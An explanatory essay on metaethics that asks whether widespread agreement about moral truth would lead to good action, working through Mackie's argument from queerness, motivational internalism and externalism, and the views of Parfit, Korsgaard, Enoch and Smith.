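# Objective Prescriptivity and Whether Moral Convergence Would Matter Without Motivation

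## Moral facts, moral motivation and the hope of agreement

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean, whether any are true, and how they bear on what people do. Philosophers usually discuss these questions using one person's judgement, but they also arise for whole civilizations. If every advanced civilization came to know what is right, would that alone give us reason to expect a good future?

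The British philosopher Derek Parfit hoped that people would come to agree about ethics. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he wrote that non-religious ethics is very young and that nobody can yet tell whether its students will all come to agree, as in mathematics, so "it is not irrational to have high hopes." The passage is quoted in *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*, a review of his later work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Some people have the stronger hope that people would also act on what they agreed about. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, describes the idea that even a global dictator, under the right conditions, would work out what makes the future valuable, come to want it and mostly bring it about. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay held this view. Forethought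 calls the kind of agreement this would need WAM-convergence, which stands for widespread, accurate and motivational convergence.

A small domestic example helps separate the steps in the dictator's story. It comes from the philosopher Michael Smith, and Faraci and McPherson (2016) retell it in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*. Two people are sitting together on a Sunday afternoon while the charity World Vision collects for famine relief. One doubts that she should give, but they argue about it and she comes to agree that she should. When the canvasser knocks, we expect her to donate. In a variation on the example, the same person, now called Ruth, has the money and still believes she ought to give, but she sends the canvasser away with nothing.

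### Whether there is a fact about what Ruth ought to do

"Ruth ought to give" looks like a claim that could be true or false, and moral realists think it is one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), they hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of these claims are true. Many realists add that the facts must not depend on us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* calls the view without this addition minimal realism and the view with it robust realism. A diamond, for example, consists of carbon whatever anyone thinks, while its price of $1,000 depends on what people take it to be worth.

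People who hope for moral discovery have robust moral facts in mind. Moral realism, in that sense, is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. If it is correct and Ruth has a duty to give, that duty, like the carbon, would still be there even if Ruth, her friend and the whole street denied it.

Moral error theory is the view that moral claims purport to state objective truths but are never true. It is usually compared to atheism. An atheist can accept that "God loves you" is a genuine assertion and still think that nothing in the world makes it true, and an error theorist thinks the same about "Ruth ought to give." J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, argued that objective values would have to direct action by their own nature, whatever anyone desired, and that nothing in the world does that.

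Non-cognitivists reject robust realism because they think that moral judgements do not aim at truth. A. J. Ayer, an early defender of the view, held that "Stealing money is wrong" works rather like "Stealing money!!" said in a tone of disapproval. Other philosophers accept moral facts but reject robust realism because they think that we make those facts, as we make the price of a diamond.

Most professional philosophers lean towards moral realism. For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. About 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. A smaller group answered a more detailed question with five positions, and about 5% of them chose error theory.

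### Whether the judgement moves her

Suppose that Ruth's judgement is true. It is a further question whether making it does anything to her.

We ordinarily expect people to be motivated by their moral judgments. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, by Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, gives the example of someone who says that eating meat is wrong. If that person shows no inclination to avoid meat, we start to doubt that they meant it. Motivation also tends to change when a person's moral judgment changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes a person who judges it right to keep a promise rather than help a stranger, and who feels drawn to keep it. If she then decides that helping the stranger is right, she will ordinarily feel drawn to do that instead. A few philosophers doubt that the pattern is this regular, but most accept it and disagree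 about what explains it.

Motivational internalism is the view that making a moral judgement necessarily involves some motivation to act on it. The plainest version, which Faraci and McPherson call Simple Internalism, is that, necessarily, if you judge that you ought to do something, you have at least some motivation to do it. Motivational externalism is the view that moral judgement and motivation are connected only contingently. An externalist can think the connection is extremely dependable, perhaps because it rests on something deep in human nature, but still holds that a mind could make the judgement and lack the motive.

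The internalist's definition requires only "some motivation", so the closed door alone does not settle the dispute. Ruth may feel a definite pull towards giving and a stronger one towards keeping her money, or she may be weak-willed. Either way, she has some motivation to give but does not act on it, and both camps can easily describe what happened.

Internalists and externalists disagree if Ruth feels no motivation at all. An internalist of the simple kind will say that she has not really made the judgement, perhaps because she is insincere, has not grasped what "ought" means, or is only reporting what other people call an obligation. An externalist can say that she judges as sincerely and competently as anybody but lacks a desire that most of us have. If none of her moral judgements motivate her at all, she is what philosophers call an amoralist.

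This dispute is separate from the one about moral facts, and both realists and their opponents are divided on it. Philosophers are also much more evenly split on this question. In the PhilPapers results, 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 39% towards externalism, and about a quarter gave some other answer.

### Reasons and motives

We can ask whether there is a reason for Ruth to give, meaning something that counts in favour of giving, or what her reason was for refusing, meaning what moved her to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) calls the first sort normative reasons and the second motivating reasons, and illustrates them with a finance minister who brings in a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which counts in favour of it. An honest minister may bring it in for that reason, which is then both normative and motivating.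 A corrupt minister may bring in the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That benefit moves her, but it does not count in favour of the tax for someone holding her office.

Here, a reason is something that favours an act, and a motive is something that moves a person to do it. Ruth may have a reason to give because the money will feed hungry people, even if that doesn't move her. If she gave to impress her friend, that would be her motive, and it would have nothing to do with the hungry people.

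Philosophers disagree about how far reasons and motivation can separate. Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead to it from motives the person already has. But he required only that the person *could* reach that conclusion, and people often fail to. Many realists say that moral truths necessarily give us reasons, or that anyone who accepts a moral claim without being moved by it is to that extent irrational. Ruth would then be open to criticism, but the canvasser would still leave empty-handed, because a person can have a reason, and be irrational in ignoring it, without ever being motivated to act on it.

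### Wanting what is good, and wanting what happens to be good

Even if Ruth does give, and gladly, we can still ask what she wants. Philosophers distinguish two answers with the Latin phrases *de re*, roughly "of the thing itself," and *de dicto*, "of what is said."

If Ruth wants to relieve famine, and this is in fact the best use of her money, then she wants something good and is motivated to do good de re. She would keep giving to famine relief even if she learned that another use of the money would be better, because famine relief is what she cares about. If she instead wants to do whatever is best, under that description, and gives to famine relief because she believes it is best, she is motivated to do good de dicto. She would then give the money elsewhere if she learned that it would do more good there.

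De dicto and de re moral motives can look the same from the outside until moral beliefs change, as they would repeatedly in a civilization discovering moral truth. Someone who wants the good de dicto, whatever it turns out to be, has a motive to act on each new discovery. Forethought points out that the same motive can also lead people to look for discoveries. Someone with only de re motives can learn the new truth and keep the old aims, unless the new judgement itself produces a new desire, as many internalists think it does. Philosophers disagree about whether the de dicto desire is admirable. Smith called it a fetish when it is the only thing that moves a person, and others have defended it.

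### From moral facts to a good future

With these distinctions in hand, the reasoning behind the hopeful view can be set out as a chain of five links:

1. There are moral facts.
2. Minds come to know them.
3. Knowing them moves those minds.
4. Being moved changes what they do.
5. What they do makes the future better.

In Ruth's case, the first link is the fact that she ought to give, and the second is her coming to know it through her friend's arguments. She then feels a pull towards giving, strong enough that she takes the money to the door, and the money feeds somebody. Any link can fail; for example, her friend might have persuaded her of something false, or the charity might waste the money.

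Moral realism by itself supplies only the first link. Realists often also want some assurance that we can find out what the moral facts are, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they have to argue for this separately. The independence that makes a fact objective also means that everyone could be mistaken about it. Internalists and externalists disagree about the third link, and a simple internalist gets only the weak form of it, *some* motivation. The fourth depends on what else people want and how badly they want it. The fifth depends on what they can do and whether they understand the world well enough to do it, which no theory about the nature of moral facts addresses.

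The chain describes one route to a good future, in which things go well *because* minds discover what is right. But there are other routes. For example, people who have never formed a moral belief may feed the hungry because they are fond of them.

Agreement enters at the second link. If many minds come to know the same facts, they will agree, and moral convergence means agreement in moral views among agents who started from different ones. This definition does not require that the shared view be true, and it does not mention motives. Some philosophers, however, use "convergence" for agreement in desire. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, recalls having once proposed that what is desirable is whatever everyone would want for its own sake if their desires and beliefs were immune to reasoned criticism, though he now thinks that the route by which he reached this proposal is a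 dead end. Convergence of that sort includes motivation, since the people who converge already want the same thing. Parfit's comparison with mathematics suggests agreement in belief, and two mathematicians can agree about a theorem without either of them wanting to do anything about it.

### Two ways in which agreement could matter

Moral convergence could matter in two ways. It could change what happens, for example by leading people to feed those who would otherwise have starved. Or it could be valuable in itself, so that a world whose inhabitants know the moral truth is better for that alone, even if everyone acts just as they would have otherwise.

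Suppose two people are asked for money on the doorstep and both refuse. Ruth knows that she ought to give, while her neighbour has never thought about it. The famine takes the same course in either case, so Ruth's knowledge does not matter in the first sense. It might still matter in the second. Someone could hold that it is better for Ruth to see the truth than to miss it, that her seeing it adds nothing, or that refusing knowingly is worse than refusing in ignorance.

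The first sense also needs care, because even if Ruth's moral knowledge does not move her, it can still affect what she does through her other motives. She might give because her friend, who knows that she agrees, is standing behind her in the hall. Similarly, the members of a civilization could agree about what is right and have no wish to do right as such, yet their agreement could change how they behave because they care what the others think of them.

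## Mackie's case against objectively prescriptive values

In the *Republic*, Plato puts philosophers in charge of the city because their education has acquainted them with the Forms, the eternal realities that he believed make things good, just or beautiful. Plato thought this knowledge alone would move them to pursue those ideals, so the city could trust them with unchecked power. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong*, J. L. Mackie (1977) took Plato's picture as a guide to what objective values would have to be like, and argued that there are no such values.

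Mackie called his main argument the argument from queerness, using "queer" in its older sense of "strange". He argued that objective prescriptivity, the supposed power of moral facts to direct action regardless of what the agent desires, would be too unlike anything else for us to believe in it. He used "values" broadly, to cover duty, obligation and being contemptible as well as good and bad.

### The steps of the argument

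Harvard University's *Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018), a lecture handout, compares moral values with phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed in to explain fire. The case against phlogiston runs:

1. If phlogiston existed, all flammable bodies would store it and release it when they burned.
2. There is nothing that all flammable bodies store and release when they burn.
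3. Therefore, phlogiston does not exist.

On the usual interpretation, Mackie's argument has the same form:

1. If moral values existed, they would be objectively prescriptive.
2. Nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive.
3. Therefore, moral values do not exist.

In each case, the first premise is a conceptual claim about what a word means, and the second is a substantive claim about what the world contains. A chemist could understand the word "phlogiston" and still have to investigate whether phlogiston existed. Mackie's argument likewise depends on what experience has taught us about the kinds of things there are. He did not think objective values were a contradiction, like round squares.

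Error theorists do not hold that everything is permitted, because they reject claims about what is permissible along with other moral claims. But not every sentence containing a moral word is false on their view. For example, "It is not the case that failing one's students for fun is wrong" should be true.

Mackie defended the conceptual claim by appealing to what people ordinarily mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* explains the idea with two commands. "Go to bed now" usually depends on something the listener wants, such as a decent night's sleep, and the speaker should withdraw it if the listener doesn't want that. "Don't murder children" still applies to someone who enjoys murdering children. Kant called commands of the second kind categorical imperatives. Mackie also thought that most of the European tradition agreed with him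 about what moral claims mean. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, for instance, described happiness as "an end absolutely prescribed by reason."

Mackie's target was demands that are supposed to hold whether or not any institution backs them. He did not object to the demands of chess rules or promising, which also apply regardless of what people want. He even allowed that it is natural to say that a stranger's suffering gives me a reason to help, whatever I desire. In his view, human institutions make this way of talking legitimate, but those institutions consist of people's thoughts, feelings and behaviour, and logic does not commit anyone to joining them.

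Mackie supported the substantive claim with two arguments. Objective values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe," and we could know about them only through a special faculty, unlike our ordinary ways of knowing things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the second argument depends on the first, since we need a peculiar faculty only if the values are themselves peculiar. But being peculiar is not enough to rule something out. *The Argument from Queerness*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that Mackie's own scientific outlook may commit him to quarks and black holes. His objection must be that the strangeness of objective values has no counterpart in that outlook.

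There is some doubt about whether Mackie himself accepted the conclusion. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, counts forty-six places where Mackie states his thesis as the claim that there are no *objective* values, and none where he says there are no *moral* values. Mackie also spends the second half of his book defending views about right and wrong, which would be odd if he thought nothing was right or wrong. Berker concludes that for Mackie moral values exist, but we make them. He admits that a few passages fit this reading badly, including one where Mackie calls himself a moral sceptic.

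Which interpretation is right makes little difference to the hope of moral discovery. If people make morality, they may still come to agree about it. But Mackie insisted that shared valuing gives us only intersubjective values, and that "intersubjectivity is not objectivity." People who converged in this way would not have discovered anything about what is valuable independently of them.

### Plato's Good and Clarke's fitness

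One of Mackie's two illustrations of what objective values would be like is Plato's Form of the Good. He wrote that knowledge of it provides the knower with "both a direction and an overriding motive." Someone who knows the Form knows what to pursue and is thereby made to pursue it, whatever desires they happen to have.

The other illustration comes from Samuel Clarke, an early eighteenth-century English philosopher who believed in necessary relations of fitness between situations and actions. Mackie took this to mean that the demand for a particular act is part of the situation itself.

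Suppose there is a famine and Ruth has money she does not need. If Clarke is right, her situation requires her to give even if she refuses, so her refusal gives us no reason to doubt the requirement. If Plato is right, she will give if she truly knows that giving is good, so refusing would show that she lacked this knowledge.

Plato's example is about motivation, and Clarke's is about what there is reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes some of the confusion about the argument to this mismatch, and suggests that the Clarke version is more charitable. That version also fits Mackie's later explanation, in *The Miracle of Theism* (1982), that to call objective prescriptions intrinsically action-guiding is to say that the reasons they give an agent are "independent of that agent's desires or purposes." Such a reason can favour an act without motivating anyone to do it.

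Still, Mackie does make the claim about motivation in his 1977 book. Moberger (2017), in *Not Just Errors*, takes him to hold that mere acquaintance with an objective value would ensure compliance, overriding every other motive. Mackie seems to have held both the claim about motivation and the claim about reasons, and his argument seems stronger if it relies only on the claim about reasons.

*The Argument from Queerness* replies to the motivational version of Mackie's argument by asking us to imagine a well-informed woman who correctly believes that an act is right and feels moved to do it. If the act were not right but everything seemed the same to her, she would presumably still believe that it was right and feel just as strongly moved. If so, the motivation comes from her state of mind and not from the value, and there is nothing very strange about states of mind that move people. A defender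 could answer that Mackie was talking about knowledge, which the mistaken woman lacks, but would then have to explain why knowledge motivates people in a way that an indistinguishable false belief does not.

The same reply is a problem for anyone who hopes that moral belief will make civilizations good. If belief is what moves people, a civilization convinced of a false morality would be moved by it as strongly as another civilization is by the true one.

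### Where the strangeness lies

Interpreters disagree about which feature of objective values Mackie's argument depends on. According to Berker, David Brink thinks that Mackie appeals sometimes to motives and sometimes to reasons, while Richard Garner and Richard Joyce think that he appeals only to reasons. For Garner, moral facts would be odd because they would make demands, and it is hard to make sense of a demand that nobody is making. Mackie himself often uses metaphors, such as comparing a demand for payment to an invisible hook fishing for the money. According to Moberger, Joyce explains these metaphors by suggesting that the ordinary notion of moral authority may itself be confused, so that nobody can state it clearly without losing what made it seem compelling.

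Jonas Olson has developed the reasons reading in the most detail. In *The Metaphysics of Reasons*, he starts from the familiar idea that reasons are facts that count in favour of acts or attitudes. If your colleague has a headache, that is a reason for you to offer an aspirin. If anything is mysterious here, it is the relation of *counting in favour of*, not the headache or the offer.

We can often explain this relation in ordinary terms. If you want good coffee, the good coffee at a café is a reason for you to go there, and your desire explains why. If you touch a piece while playing chess, you have a reason to move it, because the rules of chess require you to. These reasons are reducible, in that they depend on what someone wants or on the norms of a role or activity.

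Moral reasons would be different. If it is wrong to eat meat, everyone has a reason not to eat it, including people who love meat and take part in no activity whose rules forbid it. The favouring relation would then be irreducibly normative, meaning that no desire or convention could explain it. Olson finds this relation queer. Stockholm University's *Moral Error Theory* (2014), a summary of his book of that name, lists four queerness arguments, which concern knowledge, motivation, irreducible normativity and how moral facts depend on natural ones. Olson thinks that only the argument from irreducible normativity has much force. He thinks the argument from motivation fails because it needs a very strong motivational internalism that few of the realists he is criticising accept.

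The strangeness could also lie in moral requirements themselves rather than in the reasons to comply with them. Brink, a realist, holds that a moral requirement can apply to people whatever they want, but that whether they have a reason to comply depends on their desires and interests. This view does without irreducible reasons, but we might still wonder how a universe with no mind behind it could require anything of Ruth. On this reading, it is queer that there is a correct way to live at all, or that human beings are *meant* to be one way rather than another, whether or not they have any reason to be that way.

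Mackie's remarks on religion are the best evidence for this interpretation. He was not a theist, but he thought that objective prescriptions would be much less puzzling if there were a God. We understand how people come to see things as to be done, since people have purposes, and a God with purposes might have put something similar into the world itself. We can easily see how a creator could mean us to live in a certain way, but it is harder to see how this would give a reason to someone who did not share the creator's aims. So if irreducible reasons were the whole problem, it is unclear why Mackie thought that God would help.

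The evidence does not settle the matter. Mackie also wrote that objective requirements would exist without being the requirements of anyone, "even God," and Moberger takes him to deny that divine commands would be enough. Mackie may have meant that God would have to create the connection between an act's natural features and its wrongness, not just issue an order. Olson can also accommodate the remark, since he points out that a theist might reduce the favouring relation to God's will and find queer only those normative facts that depend on no mind, human or divine.

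### Companions in guilt

Many realists reply that if Mackie's argument worked, it would also rule out things error theorists themselves believe in. Philosophers call this the companions in guilt strategy. Terence Cuneo's version uses epistemic reasons, which are reasons for belief. Suppose you know it is raining, and that if it is raining the match is off. You then have a reason to believe the match is off. This reason does not seem to depend on your caring about the match or on your having agreed to follow any rules.

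*The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2023) gives the parity argument two premises. The first is that epistemic reasons are categorical, meaning they apply to us regardless of what we want. The second is that epistemic reasons exist. It follows that there are categorical reasons, so an error theorist cannot dismiss moral reasons merely for being categorical.

Olson at first responded by accepting an error theory about epistemic reasons too. He denied that anyone has an *irreducible* reason to believe what the evidence supports. His view still allows that one fact can be evidence for another, and that people engaged in reasoning have reasons to follow its rules, much as chess players have reasons to follow the rules of chess. This gives him a reply to the objection that his view is self-defeating because it leaves us with no reason to believe the error theory. He can say that there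 is evidence for the theory, and that anyone trying to work out whether it is true has a reducible reason to follow that evidence.

A more awkward problem is that Olson's error theories about belief and morality do not match. For belief, he accepts that there is evidence and rejects only the irreducible reason to follow it. The moral equivalent would be to accept that torture is wrong and reject only the irreducible reason not to torture, but someone who thinks torture is wrong is not a moral error theorist.

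*The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* adds that even the reducible reasons may be queer. If you want to pass a logic exam tomorrow, you have a reason to read the logic book tonight, however much you would also like to watch television. Your desire to pass explains why this reason applies to you, but it does not obviously explain why wanting something should count in favour of the means to it. If that relation is irreducible, then everyday reasons, such as a reason to go to a café because you want coffee, are queer too.

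Olson later changed his position and argued that epistemic normativity reduces to the function of belief. Morality has no such function to fall back on, so it would be queer where belief is not. Other error theorists have gone different ways:

- Christopher Cowie accepts that epistemic reasons are just as metaphysically suspicious as moral ones, but believes in them anyway, because denying them would be self-defeating and denying moral reasons would not.
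- Bart Streumer embraces an error theory about both kinds of reason, and argues that we cannot actually believe a theory as sweeping as this.
- Rowland, in *Moral Error Theory without Epistemic Error Theory*, narrows the target to second-personal reasons. These are roughly the reasons we give one another by making legitimate demands, as when you ask someone to get off your foot. Epistemic reasons are not like that, so they survive.

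Cowie's way out seems the least stable. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* compares it to the position of Alice, who rejects ghosts and ghouls because she thinks spooky things do not exist. If she later has to accept ghosts on scientific grounds, she can no longer reject ghouls just for being spooky and needs another objection to them.

Cuneo's argument seriously challenges the claim that no demands are categorical, but it falls well short of showing that moral demands are. As *The Argument from Queerness* points out, the only categorical demands might be purely formal, such as the demand that our beliefs and desires be consistent. Someone could satisfy all of those and still have appalling aims.

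### Whether queerness adds anything

Another worry is that the word "queer" adds nothing to Mackie's argument. If his point is that we do not need objective values to explain anything, he is making an ordinary argument from parsimony. If his point is that science has no place for them, he is relying on naturalism, the view that the sciences give us our best account of what exists, and he needs to defend it. If his point is that we could never know about them, the issue is how moral knowledge works. Once we separate these arguments, all that remains may be a feeling that objective values are weird, and realists can say that they do not share it.

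Olson's method lends this some support. According to a review of his *Moral Error Theory* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he accepts that appeals to queerness lead to a stalemate, since some people find nothing queer about moral properties. He tries to break the stalemate by appealing to theoretical economy and to debunking explanations, which account for our moral beliefs without assuming any are true. Moberger (2018) is more optimistic. In *The Queerness of Objective Values*, he rejects thirteen objections to the argument from queerness and concludes that two versions of it refute the kinds of realism they target.

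Even if the argument reduces to an appeal to parsimony, it may still be a good argument. If we can fully explain why people have moral beliefs without supposing that moral facts exist, we have some reason to doubt those facts, however familiar they feel. But this will not persuade a realist who thinks moral facts were never meant to explain things.

### Whether moral values have to be prescriptive

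Realists can also deny the conceptual claim. Townend (2020), in *Evaluative Realism and the Argument from Queerness*, defends the view that moral facts concern only goodness and badness, never reasons or obligations. On this view, the famine would be bad and relieving it would be good, but no further fact would direct Ruth to do anything. Many other realists accept that moral facts include reasons and deny only that these facts are intrinsically motivating.

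The comparison with phlogiston makes the conceptual claim look more secure than it is. Chemists posited phlogiston to explain combustion, so they had no use for a phlogiston that played no part in it. Some mistaken assumptions are less central to the things they concern. Mackie himself drew a comparison with colour. Our ordinary colour words may carry the assumption that redness is spread over the surface of a shovel exactly as it appears to us, and this may be a mistake. Berker points out that even if it is, we would not conclude that no shovel is red.

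It is not obvious whether "wrong" is more like "phlogiston" or more like "red". Mackie's wording leaves some room for doubt, since Moberger finds that he attributes the claim to objectivity only to "many" moral judgements and "most people". But Mackie was surely right that it sounds odd to call one act right and another wrong and then add that it is entirely up to you which you prefer. Townend's view avoids the argument from queerness by giving up the authority over conduct that many people want from objective morality.

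### What someone who knew moral truth would do

Suppose that Mackie was wrong and there are objectively prescriptive values after all. What would happen to someone who came to know about them?

If objective values are as Plato described, anyone who knew them would pursue them, so Forethought's global dictator would need only to learn what they are. Mackie describes something like this in his reply to the philosopher R. M. Hare. Hare imagined two worlds whose people care about the same things, one with objective values and one from which those values had been annihilated, and could see no difference between them. Mackie thought a difference would appear when people's concerns changed. In the world with objective values, people could acquire a new concern "merely by finding something out," while in the other they would have to develop a new feeling.

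Even Plato's account does not imply that people who learn moral truths second-hand would be moved by them. Olson takes Mackie to be talking about knowledge by acquaintance, because someone who had only heard about a value would not be in contact with whatever makes it motivating. Similarly, you can learn from experts that a painting is beautiful and feel nothing until you see it. Plato thought that knowing the Forms took years of difficult study, and in his city only the rulers manage it. Most members of a civilization would presumably learn moral truths second-hand, from teachers or books.

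If Olson is right about what objective values involve, someone who knows them learns that certain facts count in favour of certain acts whatever anyone wants. She might still not perform those acts. People often fail to believe what their evidence supports, and we do not usually infer that they had no reason to believe it. If the strange thing about objective values is instead that there is a correct way to live, she learns what it is, but this does not settle whether she has a reason to live that way or whether she wants to.

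Only the motivational reading predicts that moral knowledge produces good conduct. Realists have the least interest in defending this reading, because they can answer Mackie without it. Someone who uses Cuneo's argument to defend moral realism may be able to show that Ruth has a reason to give regardless of what she wants, but that would not give us grounds for predicting that she will give.

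## Four ways a moral fact could guide action

Plato thought moral facts would move anyone who knew them, and Clarke thought they would oblige people to act whether or not anyone was moved. Some later moral realists think moral facts interest only people who already care about what those facts concern. Others think we come across goodness in our own experience whenever we enjoy something.

These accounts lead to different predictions about minds whose desires we know nothing about. We can be fairly confident that Ruth's neighbours will feel some motivation to feed hungry people, because we know what people like them usually care about. The hope of moral discovery is more ambitious, since it requires the truth to also motivate civilizations that started out wanting quite different things.

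### Magnetic facts

On Plato's account, the fact that relieving famine is good would act on Ruth rather like a magnet, though it would be less selective. A magnet attracts iron but not wood because the two have different structures. Mackie wrote that people would pursue an objective good, but "not because of any contingent fact" about how they are constituted. Such a good would therefore have to attract every mind acquainted with it, whatever it was like and whatever it had wanted before.

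Wittgenstein considered a slightly weaker version in a lecture on ethics. Parfit's *Normativity* (2006) quotes him as saying that the absolute good would be something that everybody, whatever their tastes, would necessarily bring about or feel guilty for not bringing about. Ruth could then keep her money, but she would feel guilty. Wittgenstein called this a chimera, because no state of affairs has "the coercive power of an absolute judge."

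Magnetic facts would give us the best possible grounds for optimism about strangers, at least those who knew the facts directly and not just by hearsay. But Mackie found these facts the hardest to believe in, and they also make it hard to see how anyone could knowingly do wrong.

Christine Korsgaard raises a related problem for Thomas Hobbes in *The Sources of Normativity*. On her reading, Hobbes thought that a sovereign's authority consists in the power to punish us. Suppose I commit a crime and get away with it. The sovereign was then unable to punish me, so I had no obligation to obey, and what I did was no crime. Korsgaard thinks the same thing happens whenever we try to derive authority from some kind of power, because the authority is absent whenever the power fails. If Ruth's obligation to give consisted in the pull that a fact exerted on her, she would have no obligation whenever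 she felt no pull.

A Platonist could reply that goodness and its pull are separate, but that anyone who knows something is good feels the pull. If Ruth felt nothing, giving would still be good, and she would not know it. This saves the obligation, but the Platonist would have to explain why the knowledge and the pull go together in every possible mind.

### Reason-giving facts

Many realists now claim less than this. Parfit believed in irreducibly normative truths about what we have reason to do. For example, he thought that suffering is bad, meaning that we have reason to prevent or relieve it, and that someone in a burning building has a reason to jump into the canal below. David Enoch defends a similar view, which he calls robust realism, in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011).

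Someone who knows a fact of this kind correctly believes that she has a reason. Parfit thought that if we were fully rational, we would always do what we concluded we had most reason to do, but he did not think that the belief guarantees the act. Someone in the burning building who concludes that she should jump must still decide to jump, and if she is irrational, she may stay. These facts therefore apply to everyone, including people who are not moved by them because they do not respond to reasons.

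Korsgaard objects that realists do not explain why morality has any hold on us. She imagines a man who asks whether he really must face death rather than do something morality forbids. The realist can say it is true that he must, and can repeat the grounds for the requirement, perhaps that the act would harm many people. But the man may already accept that morality requires this of him. He wants to know why its requirements should count for so much, and realism, Korsgaard writes, "refuses to answer the normative question."

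Korsgaard compares realists to people who argue that God must exist because something has to stop the chain of causes. We can keep asking why we must do what is right, and the realist ends the questioning by declaring that some acts are obligatory in themselves. She thinks realists believe this only because they are already confident that they have obligations. If so, the belief cannot restore the confidence of someone who has lost it. Shamik Dasgupta similarly asks why anyone should promote goodness if it is a property unlike any other. *A critique of Dasgupta's normative argument against moral non-naturalism* replies that his argument rests on a mistaken assumption.

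Parfit replies to Korsgaard that the man's question is ambiguous. "I must" can mean that morality or rationality requires something of me, or that I could not bring myself to do anything else, as when someone finds that she cannot shoot an innocent person. Parfit separates the two with a test borrowed from Bernard Williams. Suppose you say that you must keep a promise to a friend, then give in to temptation and break it. If you meant that morality required you to keep it, you can still say so, but if you meant that you were incapable of letting your friend down, you have to take it back, because you have just let them down.

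If the man is asking about a requirement, Parfit thinks that "yes" is a perfectly good answer. If he is asking whether he is capable of refusing, his question is about his own psychology. Parfit also denies that we can go on asking "why?" forever. If we ask someone why she is trying to relieve suffering, she can answer that suffering is bad. We can then ask why it is bad, and Parfit admits that realists have little to say about this, but that is a question for philosophers and doesn't change her reason for acting. He thinks that "Why should I do what I have most reason to do?" is not a real question.

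I think—

the man might now reply—that morality does require me to die, and I still have no wish to. Parfit can accept this. He agrees that a great deal may depend on whether the man is moved, since several other people may die if he isn't. He insists only that this is a separate matter from whether the requirement is genuine. When Williams asked what leverage such reasons would give us over a fanatical Nazi, Parfit answered that in judging that the Nazis acted wrongly we are after truth and not influence.

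Enoch also separates authority from motivation. In *Taking Morality Seriously*, a review of Enoch's book, Sepielli says that Enoch answers the objection about motivation with an account of what it is to act for a reason. Enoch's argument from deliberation also bears on Korsgaard's complaint. As Björnsson and Francén Olinder explain in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, Enoch thinks that when we ask which option makes most sense, we are trying to discover the answer, not create it. He argues that deliberating commits us to there being facts about reasons, and that since we cannot rationally give up deliberating, we are justified in believing in them. If Enoch is right, the man facing death is already looking for a normative fact when he asks whether he must.

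Critics doubt that deliberation commits us to so much. Sepielli points out that seeing a stick in water as bent does not commit you to believing it is bent if you know about the illusion. The sense that we are discovering reasons might be an illusion too. Björnsson and Francén Olinder ask why someone could not rationally deliberate about a different question, such as which options meet a non-normative condition she has set herself. A civilization might think carefully about how to conquer the most territory without ever asking whether it had any reason to conquer anything.

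Parfit seems to be right that having authority over people is different from motivating them. But his defence of reason-giving facts gives up any claim about what people will do. Korsgaard ties obligation more closely to motivation, because she thinks that we make laws for ourselves and that their authority is the authority of our own will. But people who bound themselves in this way would not have discovered a moral truth that held whatever they willed, so her view gives up the independence that realists wanted.

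### Whether reason would bring everyone to want the same things

We could infer much more about strangers from reason-giving facts if every rational mind responded to them in the same way. Smith once argued, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), that moral requirements are requirements of reason and that fully rational agents would converge in their desires. On this view, learning that an act is right means learning that you would want yourself to do it if you were fully rational, and it would be incoherent to learn this and remain indifferent.

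Hassan (2019) explains in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* that Smith's evidence for convergence was partly historical. People once disagreed about slavery as stubbornly as they now disagree about other things, and moral argument helped end that disagreement. Smith thought the best explanation was that people were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but that reason can reveal.

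Hassan replies that people can come to agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the truth. Skilled speakers can win people over with bad arguments, and people are afraid of standing out. In a 1930s experiment, people in a dark room differed widely about how a spot of light appeared to move, but their judgements became more similar when they had to describe the movement to a group. A people whose land is occupied by a stronger one may also lose the resources that kept its moral views alive. Hassan does not show that causes like these ended the disagreement about slavery, but Smith would need a detailed history to rule them out.

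Even if humans agreed about morality because they reasoned well, it would be risky to assume that non-human reasoners would agree with them. Humans share much besides reason, including long childhoods and a need for one another's company, and some of their agreement may depend on that.

James Lenman's *Michael Smith and the Daleks* (1999) uses the Daleks, the alien villains of the British television series *Doctor Who*, to illustrate the problem. Lenman describes them as brilliant logicians and chess players who care most about conquering territory and exterminating everyone who is not a Dalek. They are dangerous because they reason so well about how to do this, and Lenman sees no reason to expect that better reasoning would lead them to give it up.

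Smith thought our ordinary moral disagreements presuppose convergence. If one person judges an act right and another judges it wrong, at least one of them is mistaken, and we expect rational people to avoid mistakes. Lenman answers that we can disagree with the Daleks about what they should do without expecting any argument to persuade them. People really do disagree about whether a gallery should buy a Turner or a Pollock, even if reasoning would never settle it.

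Whether the Daleks are rational depends on what "rational" means. If it means little more than being consistent, they seem rational. If it includes caring about other people's suffering, they are not, but then Smith's claim is only that everyone who already has certain moral concerns would converge. Lenman compares this with Aristotle's more modest view that ethical argument works on people who have been well brought up.

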